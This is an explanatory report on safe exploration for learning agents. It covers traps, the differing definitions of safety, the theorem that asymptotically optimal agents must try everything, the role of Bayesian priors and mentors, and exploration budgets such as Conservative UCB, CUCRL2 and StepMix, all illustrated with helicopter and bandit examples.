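# Safe exploration for AI agents: simulation, limits on scope, exploration budgets and demonstrations

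## What is exploration, and when is it dangerous?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without causing serious or permanent damage. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and observing the results. Most of the methods come from robotics and industrial control, where a bad trial can wreck the equipment. The problem now also applies to software agents built on language models, whose trials may include deleting files or sending messages.

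### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts, and learns from the results. After each action it receives a reward, a number that scores how well things are going, and its objective is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run. The rule it uses to pick an action in each situation is called its policy, and it learns by changing that policy.

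Researchers usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition probability T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. In the cases that matter here, the agent does not know T at the start and has to learn what its actions do by taking them.

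*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) describes a radio-controlled helicopter that learned to do flips at Stanford, which is a good running example. Its state was its position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. An action was a setting of four controls. Two tilted the helicopter forwards or sideways, one worked the tail rotor, and the last, the collective pitch, set how hard the main rotor pushed and in which direction. The controller issued ten commands a second. The reward combined 24 terms, which penalised departures from the intended flight path and large or abrupt control movements.

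Exploration means taking actions that do not currently look best, to learn what they do. The standard reason for it, given in *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996), is that an unlucky early sample can make the best action look bad, and an agent that does not explore may never try it again. Suppose the agent can enter the flip in two ways, a gentle one worth 6 points on average and a sharp one worth 10. A gust of wind spoils the first sharp attempt, which scores 2. If the agent always picks the entry with the higher estimate, it will now choose the gentle one on every flight. It will never collect the data that would correct its low estimate of the sharp entry, and it will lose an average of 4 points a flight.

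### Two common rules, both blind to danger

The simplest exploration rule is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε, the agent picks an action uniformly at random; otherwise it picks the action it estimates to be best. With ε at 0.01 and ten commands a second, the helicopter would execute a random command about every ten seconds, or about 60 times in a ten-minute flight. The probability of a random action is the same at one metre above the ground as at 100 metres.

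The second rule is optimism about the untried. The agent assumes that anything it has not tested is excellent until the evidence is strongly against it. One well-known version, R-max, gives every action whose effects are not yet well known a bonus equal to the largest reward possible anywhere in the MDP (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*). This is far more efficient than random trials because the agent heads for the gaps in its knowledge, but it is far more dangerous on a helicopter. The agent has never been upside down one metre above the grass, so the rule gives that state the top bonus and the agent deliberately flies there.

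Abbeel and Ng made this objection to E3, an older algorithm that drives a system towards states its model describes poorly, in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2005). They argued that E3 would require manoeuvres that crash a helicopter, and that in a chemical plant it might well cause an explosion. Random commands can be less dangerous, because each lasts only a tenth of a second and the next ordinary command can often correct it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of five research problems about accidents, Amodei, Olah and colleagues note that a strategy which explores coherently over a long period may do more harm than random actions.

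Exploration can be dangerous even when a human does it. Abbeel and Ng report in a footnote that their project's first crash happened under manual control, when a pilot was testing the helicopter's limits by moving the sticks through their extreme ranges. The strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air.

### Recoverable mistakes and traps

A quarter of the way through a forward flip, a helicopter points straight down, so its rotor pushes sideways and it falls. Once it is fully inverted, the controller reverses the collective pitch so that the rotor pushes upwards again, and the helicopter climbs back. An agent that gets this timing slightly wrong loses a few extra metres of height and can try again. If it starts the flip too low, the same error crashes the helicopter, and no command can get it flying again.

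The wreck is a trap, meaning a state or set of states from which the agent can never get back to good outcomes. The example also shows that the danger of an action depends on the situation. Height makes learning to flip a helicopter safer, but it makes learning to hover more dangerous for a beginner. Moldovan and Abbeel describe novice pilots who try out the controls while staying low enough that they could land safely just by switching the helicopter off.

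A world without traps is ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel define this to mean that for every pair of states s and s′, some policy gets from s to s′ with probability 1, or, informally, that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". (The word has a narrower sense for Markov chains, and fixing the policy turns an MDP into one. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) also requires that such a chain not get stuck in a cycle, but reachability is what matters for safety.) Moldovan and Abbeel object that almost all exploration methods assume ergodicity and treat it as a harmless technicality, though it rarely holds in practical problems.

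The assumption matters because of how the field measures learning. The usual yardstick is regret, the reward an agent loses over its whole run compared with a reference policy:

Regret(T) = Σₜ (reward of the reference policy at step t − reward of the agent at step t), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Suppose the reference policy earns 1 point a step, and the agent makes 50 recoverable mistakes, each losing it 20 points, before it has learned the task. Its regret is 1,000 however long it runs, which is 10% of the reference policy's total over 10,000 steps but only 1% over 100,000. If the agent instead crashes at step 1,000 and earns nothing afterwards, its regret is 9,000 over 10,000 steps and 99,000 over 100,000. Such a crash is a catastrophe, meaning harm that no later good performance can make up for. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*,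 observe that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours. In an environment with traps, trying everything provably leads to catastrophe.

A cautious agent needs a baseline policy to fall back on. This is an existing policy that is trusted to be acceptable, though it may not be the best. For the helicopter, it could be a controller that can hover. Doing nothing is often a poor baseline. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, for which stopping suddenly is not passive. Cutting the helicopter's engine in the middle of a flip would also be a poor choice.

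### Why fixed rules run out, and six alternatives

Engineers often prevent dangerous exploration by hand-coding safety rules. Amodei and colleagues describe a learning helicopter with a rule that overrides its policy whenever it gets too close to the ground, making it spin up its rotors to gain height. They say this approach works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. It stops working as agents become more autonomous and take on more complex tasks, such as running a power grid or carrying out a search-and-rescue operation, because nobody can list all the possible failures in advance.

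The flip shows that a single new manoeuvre can make a safety rule dangerous. "Near the ground, add thrust" is a sound rule for an upright helicopter, but when the helicopter is inverted, the same thrust drives it into the ground.

In place of fixed rules, Amodei and colleagues list six lines of research:

- Risk-sensitive objectives. The agent maximises something other than average reward, such as its worst-case result, or pays a penalty for variance. In 2016 these methods were still untested with deep neural networks.
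- Demonstrations. Recorded expert behaviour shows the agent where good performance lies, so that it needs little exploration or none. It can also supply a baseline policy from which later exploration strays only a limited distance.
- Simulated exploration. Crashes in a simulator cost nothing. Amodei and colleagues expect that some real-world exploration will probably always remain necessary, since simulators cannot capture complex situations perfectly.
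- Bounded exploration. The agent runs freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable or does limited harm, as with a quadcopter far above the ground.
- Trusted policy oversight. The agent may try only what a trusted policy could recover from. A dive is fine if that policy can pull out in time.
- Human oversight. A person checks risky actions first. There may be too many of them, or they may come too fast to judge, so the agent has to recognise which ones are worth a question and have something safe to do while it waits.

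This report covers all but the first in full below, though trusted policies appear mainly as the baselines and ways back to safety that other methods depend on. The 2016 list does not separately include exploration budgets, which cap the total loss or risk an agent may incur while it learns. The closest entry is a form of bounded exploration that keeps the probability of a hugely negative reward below some small value.

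### Three meanings of "safe"

These methods do not all guarantee the same thing. Suppose two helicopters each get one penalty point for every step, a tenth of a second, that they spend less than two metres above the ground. Helicopter A drops below two metres for one step on every flight. Helicopter B stays well above two metres on 99 flights out of 100, but on the hundredth it hits the ground and lies there for the remaining 100 steps. Both average one point per flight.

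| | Helicopter A | Helicopter B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per flight | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of entering the band during a flight | 100% | 1% |
| Flights from which it comes back | all | 99 in 100 |

The most popular definition of safety uses the first row, requiring the expected total cost of a run to stay below a threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes its popularity to the fact that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so existing algorithms are easy to adapt. With a threshold of 1, both helicopters count as safe.

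A stricter definition caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. With a cap of 5%, B passes and A fails. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the two formulations are not equivalent, although one can stand in for the other. The survey by Wachi and colleagues gives the link:

P(the agent ever enters an unsafe state) ≤ E(number of steps it spends in unsafe states).

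Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below 0.05 therefore also keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below 5%. This rule can be more cautious than necessary. It would reject B, which averages 1 unsafe step, even though B meets the 5% cap. If the run ends at the first unsafe step, the count can only be 0 or 1, so the expected number equals the probability.

The third meaning is the ability to return. Neither number reflects that A always came back and B once did not. Moldovan and Abbeel call an exploration policy δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, a return policy exists that brings it back with probability at least δ. If δ is 0.999 and the helicopters are recalled at the end of each flight, A passes and B fails. The agent must also be able to choose the return policy using only what it knows. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of two equally likely maps,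 where the way home is the upper route on one and the lower route on the other. A way back exists on both maps, but an agent that does not know which map is correct cannot rely on it.

Being able to return is not enough for safe exploration either. Turchetta and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, tested a simulated rover on a 120-by-70-metre patch of Martian terrain containing a crater. A version that checked only for a way back ruled nothing out, because every place on its map was reachable from every other. A version that avoided unsafe steps but ignored the way back soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. The full method, which checked both, explored over 80% of the ground that was safely reachable.

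Each definition also leaves the period it covers unspecified, and for a learning agent the choice of period can matter more than the choice of definition. If each flight has a 0.1% chance of a crash, the chance of completing 1,000 training flights without one is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For this reason, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) requires the total chance of catastrophe, not just the average per step, to shrink towards zero. Most practical methods give weaker guarantees. According to Mestres and colleagues, standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety during or after training, and even the common algorithms that enforce a cost limit generally do not guarantee it throughout learning. Their own algorithm bounds the violation during training with high probability, and it produced policies that ran on a humanoid robot and a small drone.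 They acknowledge that the version they used in practice does not meet all the assumptions of their proof.

### An early test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a small benchmark from DeepMind, shows what ordinary exploration does when the agent can observe how close it is to breaking a safety limit. The benchmark is a set of toy worlds on grids of at most ten by ten cells. In one of them, a robot that is not waterproof must cross an island to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step deducts 1, and entering the water breaks the robot and ends the attempt. At every step the agent also receives its distance to the nearest water, which must stay above zero both during and after learning.

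Leike and colleagues trained two then-current deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Rainbow began with entirely random actions and cut the random share to 1% over the first 900,000 steps. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither had a way to use the distance signal, so the result is not evidence against methods that do. It does show how much ordinary training relies on the reset at the start of each attempt, which here replaced the robot more than 100 times.

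## Can an agent make its own exploration safe?

An agent without resets has to recognise a dangerous action before first taking it, and in some worlds no agent can do that.

### Heaven or Hell

The simplest such world is the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which from anything it can observe beforehand. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an early paper on ideal agents, posed the same choice and concluded that no single system can perform well in both possible worlds.

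Suppose Heaven gives 1 point a step, Hell gives nothing, and the run lasts 10,000 steps. An agent that goes left has no regret if Heaven is on the left and a regret of 10,000 if it is on the right. Flipping a coin gives an expected regret of 5,000 in either case. An agent that goes left with probability 0.8 expects to lose 2,000 points if Heaven is on the left and 8,000 if it is on the right. No rule can guarantee an expected regret below half the available reward, however long the run or fast the computer, because the agent cannot know which side Heaven is on before it chooses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses this example to show that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable, meaning that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the length of the run.

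Every positive result therefore needs an extra assumption. Researchers can assume that all mistakes are recoverable, give the agent some knowledge of the dangers, or let it ask for help. They can also change the measure of success, so that the agent is always compared only with the best it could still do from its current state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* points out that an agent that has entered Hell succeeds by this measure, because all its remaining actions are equally good.

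### Optimal from here on

The formal name for this yardstick is asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). It uses the agent's value, a weighted average of its future rewards in which later rewards usually count for less. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a value of 1 means the maximum reward forever. Write h for everything that has happened so far, V(h) for the value the agent will actually get from this point, and V*(h) for the best value any policy could get from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

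V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as time goes on, with probability 1, in every computable environment.

A computable environment is any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This enormous class includes worlds that have traps, change their rules, or never return to the same state. A weaker version of asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance shrink to zero over time, which allows occasional bad stretches forever.

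An agent that has wrecked its helicopter passes this test, because every command now earns nothing, so the best possible value and the agent's value are both 0. Low regret is a much harder target, because it compares the agent with what was possible at the beginning. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that the more lenient standard is still unsafe to aim for.

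### Why the agent has to try everything

The theorem needs one assumption, called No Heaven, that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. The agent can still receive maximal reward at times. Without this assumption, an agent that already had the best possible future could stop exploring and lose nothing.

The core of the proof is a "Try Everything" lemma. For example, a helicopter might fly indefinitely, without repairs or resets, and its ordinary flying might have a value of 0.7. It could go into a steep dive whenever it passes a height of 50 metres, but after three dives that gained it nothing, it stops diving for good. The lemma shows that this agent cannot be asymptotically optimal.

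1. Construct a second world that matches the true one exactly until the fourth dive. After the fourth dive, it pays the maximum reward at every step forever.
2. This second world is computable, since a program need only simulate the true world and count dives. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore succeed there too.
3. The agent never makes the fourth dive, so both worlds show it the same things and it behaves identically in both. Its value in the second world is also 0.7.
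4. Each time the helicopter passes 50 metres in the second world, a value of 1 is one dive away. The gap of 0.3 keeps coming back, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

The same argument applies whether the agent gives up after four dives or four million. It also extends to long sequences of actions. If the agent keeps carrying out the first nine steps of some plan, there is a computable world in which adding the tenth step leads to Heaven, so it must keep trying the tenth as well. The full lemma states that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out every computable plan infinitely many times from each recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

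Thompson sampling, an exploration method that Cohen and colleagues list among the known asymptotically optimal agents, shows how an agent comes to behave like this. The agent picks one possible world at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. If it gives a 5% probability to a world in which flying into the ground brings the highest reward, about one pick in 20 will send it into the ground.

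### Destroyed or incapacitated

If each dive has at least a 1% chance of wrecking the helicopter, the chance of surviving k dives is at most 0.99^k, which is 37% after 100 dives and less than 1% after 500. Because the agent will always dive again, its chance of surviving forever is zero.

Cohen and colleagues state the result for any event. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with more than some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, they call the second outcome incapacitation. The proof doesn't depend on who suffers, so the event could also be a blackout or a death that the agent is in a position to cause. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents the conclusion is slightly weaker, since opportunities may continue as long as the share of time they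 take up shrinks towards zero.

"Incapacitated" is a loaded word for the second outcome. Cohen and colleagues concede that it does not suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world could become unable to cause its own destruction only by losing much of its ability to act. That is plausible for a helicopter in open air, but less so for one whose owners have moved it into a padded hangar, where crashes do no damage and it can still practise every manoeuvre. The theorem does not distinguish between these cases, so it does not rule out safe exploration in a place that someone else has made safe.

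Cohen and colleagues also ran a small experiment on ten-by-ten grids. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points at every step forever after, and the same chance of containing a dispenser that usually gave 1 point. Three asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling, explored until they fell into traps. An agent that left its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were did better than all three.

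### Agents the theorem does not cover

No agent that could be built meets the theorem's condition, because *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that an asymptotically optimal agent cannot be computable. For any deterministic program, one can write a world that runs a copy of the program to predict its next action and rewards only a different action. The program never gets any reward in that world, even though a full score was available. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning to designers whose ideal is an agent that succeeds in every possible world.

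The second step of the proof fails if the agent has prior knowledge. If the agent knows that the fourth dive will work like the first three, it no longer has to allow for a world in which the fourth dive leads to Heaven, and it can stop diving once it has enough evidence. This knowledge does not make the first dive safer, which would require the agent to know something about dives before making one.

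The theorem also sets no time by which the agent will be destroyed. An agent that dived only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would still dive infinitely often, but only six times in its first million steps. At a 1% risk per dive, those six dives would carry about a 6% chance of a crash. If the helicopter will be retired after a million steps, the certainty of eventual destruction is irrelevant. Asymptotic optimality gives the owner no assurance about that period either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that any finite number of steps is irrelevant to asymptotic optimality, so an agent can perform badly for its whole working life and still meet the definition.

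The proof also does not apply to an agent with modest goals. The proof's contradiction depended on a 0.3 gap between the agent's value and the best possible value never closing. If the designers ask only for a value within 0.3 of the best possible, a helicopter that earns 0.7 can avoid the dive in every world, because no value can exceed 1. The designers could also ask the agent only to match the performance of a trusted policy, which does not force it to test everything that policy avoids.

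### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, does not guarantee success in every world. It starts with a prior, which assigns some probability to each computable world, and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. It then follows whichever plan has the highest expected value under its current beliefs. This makes it Bayes-optimal, and it explores only when it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would also be weakly asymptotically optimal, but *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* reports a later proof that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can have this property.

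Cohen and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. The agent has two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the switch never happening and spreads the other half over the possible switching times, with probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) for each i. It therefore assigns a 1/4 chance to the second action giving 1 from the start (i = 0). Each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the first step carries a tenth of the total weight.

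An agent that never tries the second action has a value of 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries the action once, at step 0, and keeps using it only if it pays. With probability 1/4 it gets 1 point forever. Otherwise it loses the first step and collects 0.5 afterwards, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

so exploring is better than never exploring.

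Now suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every switching time up to 100. The probability that the switch never comes rises to 102/103, leaving 1/103 for all later times combined. Even if the agent could collect full reward in every one of those remaining worlds, a further test would be worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 it gets by leaving the action alone. It never tests again. The same arithmetic stops it after any failed test from step 9 onwards.

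Stopping may be a mistake, because there is still nearly a 1% chance that the second action will one day give double the reward, and the agent will never find out. An asymptotically optimal agent would go on testing forever. That would do little harm here, but it would be fatal if each test carried a 1% risk of a crash.

The example also shows that Cohen and colleagues overstate their result when they write that it applies to any agent that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. AIXI excludes none, but the result does not apply to it because AIXI may treat a world as possible and still decide that the world is too unlikely to be worth testing.

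### Who decides what is worth a try?

Cohen and colleagues call AIXI's decision to stop exploring reasonable, but they propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor instead. They compare this to parents arranging a child's surroundings so that she could break an arm but not her neck. By the time she grows up, she should know enough to recognise which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate. Under this proposal, exploration is safe only if the mentor is available and able to avoid the traps. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that false beliefs could still lead the agent to destruction while it is pursuing reward rather than exploring.

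A Bayes-optimal agent already weighs the risks of exploring, but it may still need a parent, because Bayes-optimality puts almost no limit on behaviour until someone specifies the prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic" prior, under which the agent is nearly certain that any departure from one particular policy will lead to Hell. As long as that policy earns a little reward, the agent never departs from it, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the belief. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, and the favoured policy gets every third bit right. The Bayes-optimal agent will score 1/3 forever, though random guessing would score 1/2.

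A system that only predicts does not have this weakness. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that a different choice of universal prior causes an ideal predictor to make only a limited number of extra errors, because the data correct it whatever it believes. An agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions, so it learns to predict what follows from its present behaviour but may stay wrong about what would follow from anything else it could do.

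A prior can also lead an agent to take too much risk. Suppose the agent in Heaven or Hell has a third option that gives a reward of 0.5 forever, and it believes there is a 51% chance that Heaven is on the left. Going left has an expected value of 0.51, so a Bayes-optimal agent goes left and accepts a 49% chance of Hell. If rewards can't go below 0, the designer can't make Hell far worse than Heaven is good. But a much heavier penalty can make the agent too cautious. On Cohen and colleagues' grids, the agents initially treated an unknown cell as equally likely to be a trap, an empty cell, a wall or a dispenser, so entering one has an expected value of at most 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 1 = −6.75 a step. A Bayes-optimal agent would stay where it started and get no reward, even on a grid with a clear path to a dispenser.

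One repair is to make the agent explore even when its prior implies that exploring isn't worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling for this. Thompson sampling frees the agent from a dogmatic prior, but it also restores asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent to try everything. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already pointed out that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore all the traps, because they "might contain hidden treasure".

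A third view is that an agent should explore according to the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do once it knows a test's result. In the two-action example, the first test raised the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, a net gain of 0.0875. On this view, an agent with a good prior needs no separate exploration rule or special restraint. This is hard to fault as a description of ideal behaviour, but it is equivalent to Bayes-optimality and depends on the prior in the same way.

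An agent can explore more usefully if it can be unsure about reward while being confident about harm. An agent flying a helicopter at 100 metres may not know which of two entries into a flip scores higher, but if it knows that neither will lose more than a few metres of height, it can safely test both. The agent needs a source for that confidence. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) works out how much a small amount of it helps when no mentor is available. In the paper's model, the agent sees a new situation in each round and either abstains, which always scores 0, or commits to an existing policy, which scores at most 1 but may score arbitrarily far below zero.

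The existing policy also does well in familiar situations, and similar situations have similar results, with the score changing by at most L points for each unit of distance between them. If L is 1 and the policy scores 0.5 in the most familiar situation, it cannot score below −1.5 two units away, but it might score −999.5 a thousand units away. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only within a trusted distance of familiar situations, and only where evidence has not already shown that committing is harmful. The trusted distance is larger for longer runs, which have more time to make up for a loss. If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the average regret per round shrinks to zero. The guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of features describing a situation grows.

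Liaw and Plaut also prove that this caution is necessary. If extreme situations are common enough, an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution fails when every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 rounds, every situation lies 1,000 units from the familiar one, and L equals 1. Committing might score 1 every time, or it might score −999. The agent can't learn which is true by abstaining. If it tests once, it could lose 999 points, but if it never tests, it could miss out on 1,000. This is the same dilemma as in Heaven or Hell.

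## How does an exploration budget work?

In Liaw and Plaut's model, an agent that abstains earns nothing, so it can never save up enough reward to cover the loss from a bad trial. An agent with a baseline policy that already earns a decent reward can set part of that reward aside to cover losses from actions whose results it cannot predict. Some exploration budgets limit the reward lost compared with the baseline, and others limit harm, which the designers score separately from reward.

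### Saving up for a trial

The simplest setting is a multi-armed bandit, a world with only one state. In each round the agent picks one of several options and sees a noisy reward for that option alone. Its choice doesn't affect which options are available later, so a bad choice lowers reward but never leads to a trap. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to test new web page designs but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time.

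Write μ₀ for the average reward of the baseline option and α for the fraction the company is willing to lose. The budget after t rounds is

Budget(t) = (sum of the average rewards of the options chosen so far) − (1 − α) × μ₀ × t,

and it must stay at or above zero in every round. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, decides each round as follows:

1. For each alternative, compute a confidence interval around its observed average reward. The interval narrows as trials accumulate.
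2. Take as the candidate the option whose interval has the highest upper end.
3. Work out what the budget would be after trying the candidate, if every alternative were only as good as the lower end of its interval.
4. If that figure is zero or more, try the candidate. Otherwise play the baseline.

Optimism therefore selects what to try, and pessimism decides whether the agent can afford it.

Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 on average and α is 0.1. The agent must average at least 0.45 a round, so each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested option might earn nothing, since rewards average between 0 and 1, so the agent has to count a trial of it as a loss of 0.45. The budget reaches 0.45 after nine baseline rounds, and the agent tries the option in round 10.

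If there is a single alternative and it really earns 0.6, the agent learns little from the early trials. With the tighter of Wu and colleagues' two confidence formulas and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the lower bound stays at zero for about the first 40 trials, so each one uses up the budget from nine baseline rounds. As the bound then rises, the agent gets some of its budget back, because step 3 scores past trials by the latest bound. The bound reaches 0.1 at around the 63rd trial, so all 63 trials now count as losing 0.35 each instead of 0.45, which adds 6.3 points back to the budget.

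After about 180 trials and 530 baseline rounds, these refunds exceed what each new trial takes from the budget, and the agent can stop playing the baseline. The lower bound is only 0.3 at that point. It reaches 0.45 after about 720 trials, and from then on a new trial takes nothing from the budget even without refunds. Every trial earned more than a baseline round, so the true budget was never at risk. Over the 530 baseline rounds, the agent earned about 53 points less than it would have by playing the better option, and it played the baseline only because it did not know which option was better.

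### What the guarantee costs

A cruder method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays the baseline until the savings would cover the worst total loss an ordinary bandit algorithm could incur, then starts to explore. If that loss is 300 points and each baseline round saves 0.05, the agent needs 6,000 baseline rounds before its first trial. BudgetFirst multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in this example.

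Conservative UCB has regret of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where n is the number of rounds, K is the number of alternatives and L grows very slowly with n. An ordinary algorithm has the first term anyway. The second is the price of the constraint, and in a long run it becomes a small part of the total. Wu and colleagues also prove that every algorithm must pay a price of order K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if the constraint has to hold only in the final round.

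They tested the algorithm on simulated bandits with a baseline of 0.5, one alternative worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4. With α at 0.1, its average regret approached that of unconstrained UCB as the runs grew longer. Another algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, achieved lower regret by exploring early and breaking the constraint in the first rounds.

The guarantee holds with high probability and covers expected rewards, so bad luck can still push the company's actual takings below 90% of normal. Wu and colleagues give a second method that protects actual rewards when the baseline's reward is fixed. However, the reward lost by meeting the constraint then grows with 1/(αμ₀)², a factor of 400 here instead of 20. They do not know whether this larger loss is necessary.

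The budget can also grow too large. An agent that has played the baseline for a million rounds has a budget of 50,000 points, which would let it earn nothing for more than 110,000 consecutive rounds.

### When a trial changes what comes next

In a bandit, playing the baseline always rebuilds the budget. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that this may not work in an MDP, because a trial can leave the agent in a state that the baseline policy would never have reached.

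With the same baseline of 0.5 and floor of 0.45, an agent might try an action that earns nothing and puts it in a poor state, where the baseline policy earns only 0.2 a step and takes ten steps to get back to normal. The trial uses 0.45 of the budget, and each recovery step uses another 0.25, even though the agent is now following its trusted policy. The total is 2.95, which takes 59 normal baseline steps to save. An agent that had saved for only nine steps would have broken the constraint.

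Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm, CUCRL2, therefore evaluates whole policies. It keeps confidence intervals for every reward and transition probability and computes the policy that would do best if the world were as favourable as those intervals allow. It then estimates that policy's reward in the least favourable world the intervals allow, and subtracts an allowance for the time the policy might spend in poor states before settling down. If the reward already accumulated is enough to cover the possible shortfall, the agent runs the new policy for a limited time. Otherwise, it runs the baseline.

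The regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps T, as it does without the constraint. But the time spent on the baseline can also grow with √T, whereas in a bandit it stays nearly constant.

In a test on managing a small warehouse's stock, the baseline earned an average reward of 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. CUCRL2 kept to the constraint at every setting of α tested. The unconstrained version often broke the constraint in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

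The proof assumes that the MDP is ergodic in a far stronger sense than Moldovan and Abbeel's. Every fixed policy, however bad, must get from any state to any other in a finite expected time. This rules out any world in which a helicopter can crash permanently, so the guarantee covers poor performance but not states the agent can't leave. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration is possible without this assumption when the run has no resets. With resets, the problem is much closer to a bandit problem, because the baseline starts each attempt from the same place.

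### No savings between episodes

Resets also allow a stricter rule. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) require the policy used in each episode (one attempt, from start to reset) to have an expected reward above a fixed threshold, however well earlier episodes went.

The agent can no longer save up reward, so it has to explore within the gap between the baseline's reward and the threshold. Li and colleagues' algorithm, StepMix, starts each episode with the baseline and switches to a more exploratory policy partway through. It finds the earliest switch whose pessimistic reward estimate still meets the threshold, then randomizes to use up the rest of the gap.

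Suppose an episode has three steps and the threshold is 2.2. If the agent switches after two baseline steps, its pessimistic estimate is 2.3, which passes. If it switches after one, the estimate is 1.9, which fails. The two plans differ only in the second step, so StepMix takes the exploratory action there with probability

(2.3 − 2.2) / (2.3 − 1.9) = 0.25.

The combined estimate is 0.75 × 2.3 + 0.25 × 1.9 = 2.2, which equals the threshold. As the agent gathers data, its estimates become less pessimistic and it switches earlier, until it no longer needs the baseline.

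A small gap between the baseline and the threshold slows learning. Part of the extra regret grows with one over the gap squared, so halving the gap makes that part four times as large. In simulated worlds with five states and three-step episodes, StepMix met the threshold throughout and still found the best policy, while an unconstrained algorithm fell below the threshold in early episodes.

Li and colleagues say that a per-episode guarantee has physical meaning, such as ensuring that a robot isn't damaged while it learns to walk. But their constraint only sets a minimum for each episode's expected reward, so it can allow a policy with a small chance of wrecking the robot if the policy's other outcomes are good enough.

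### Budgets for harm

The methods so far treat safety as earning enough reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei reject this approach because it confuses an agent's task performance with its safety. For example, a recommender system that showed people harmful material could still meet Wu and colleagues' revenue constraint if the material sold.

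They propose to make the constrained MDP the standard model instead. It adds one or more cost functions to the usual states, actions and rewards. A cost function might give 1 for each step in which the robot touches something fragile and 0 otherwise. The agent must then

maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d,

where the designers choose the limit d. This is the popular definition from the first section, under which both example helicopters counted as safe.

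Ray and colleagues argue that if designers subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, they can't tell in advance which penalty will produce the required level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

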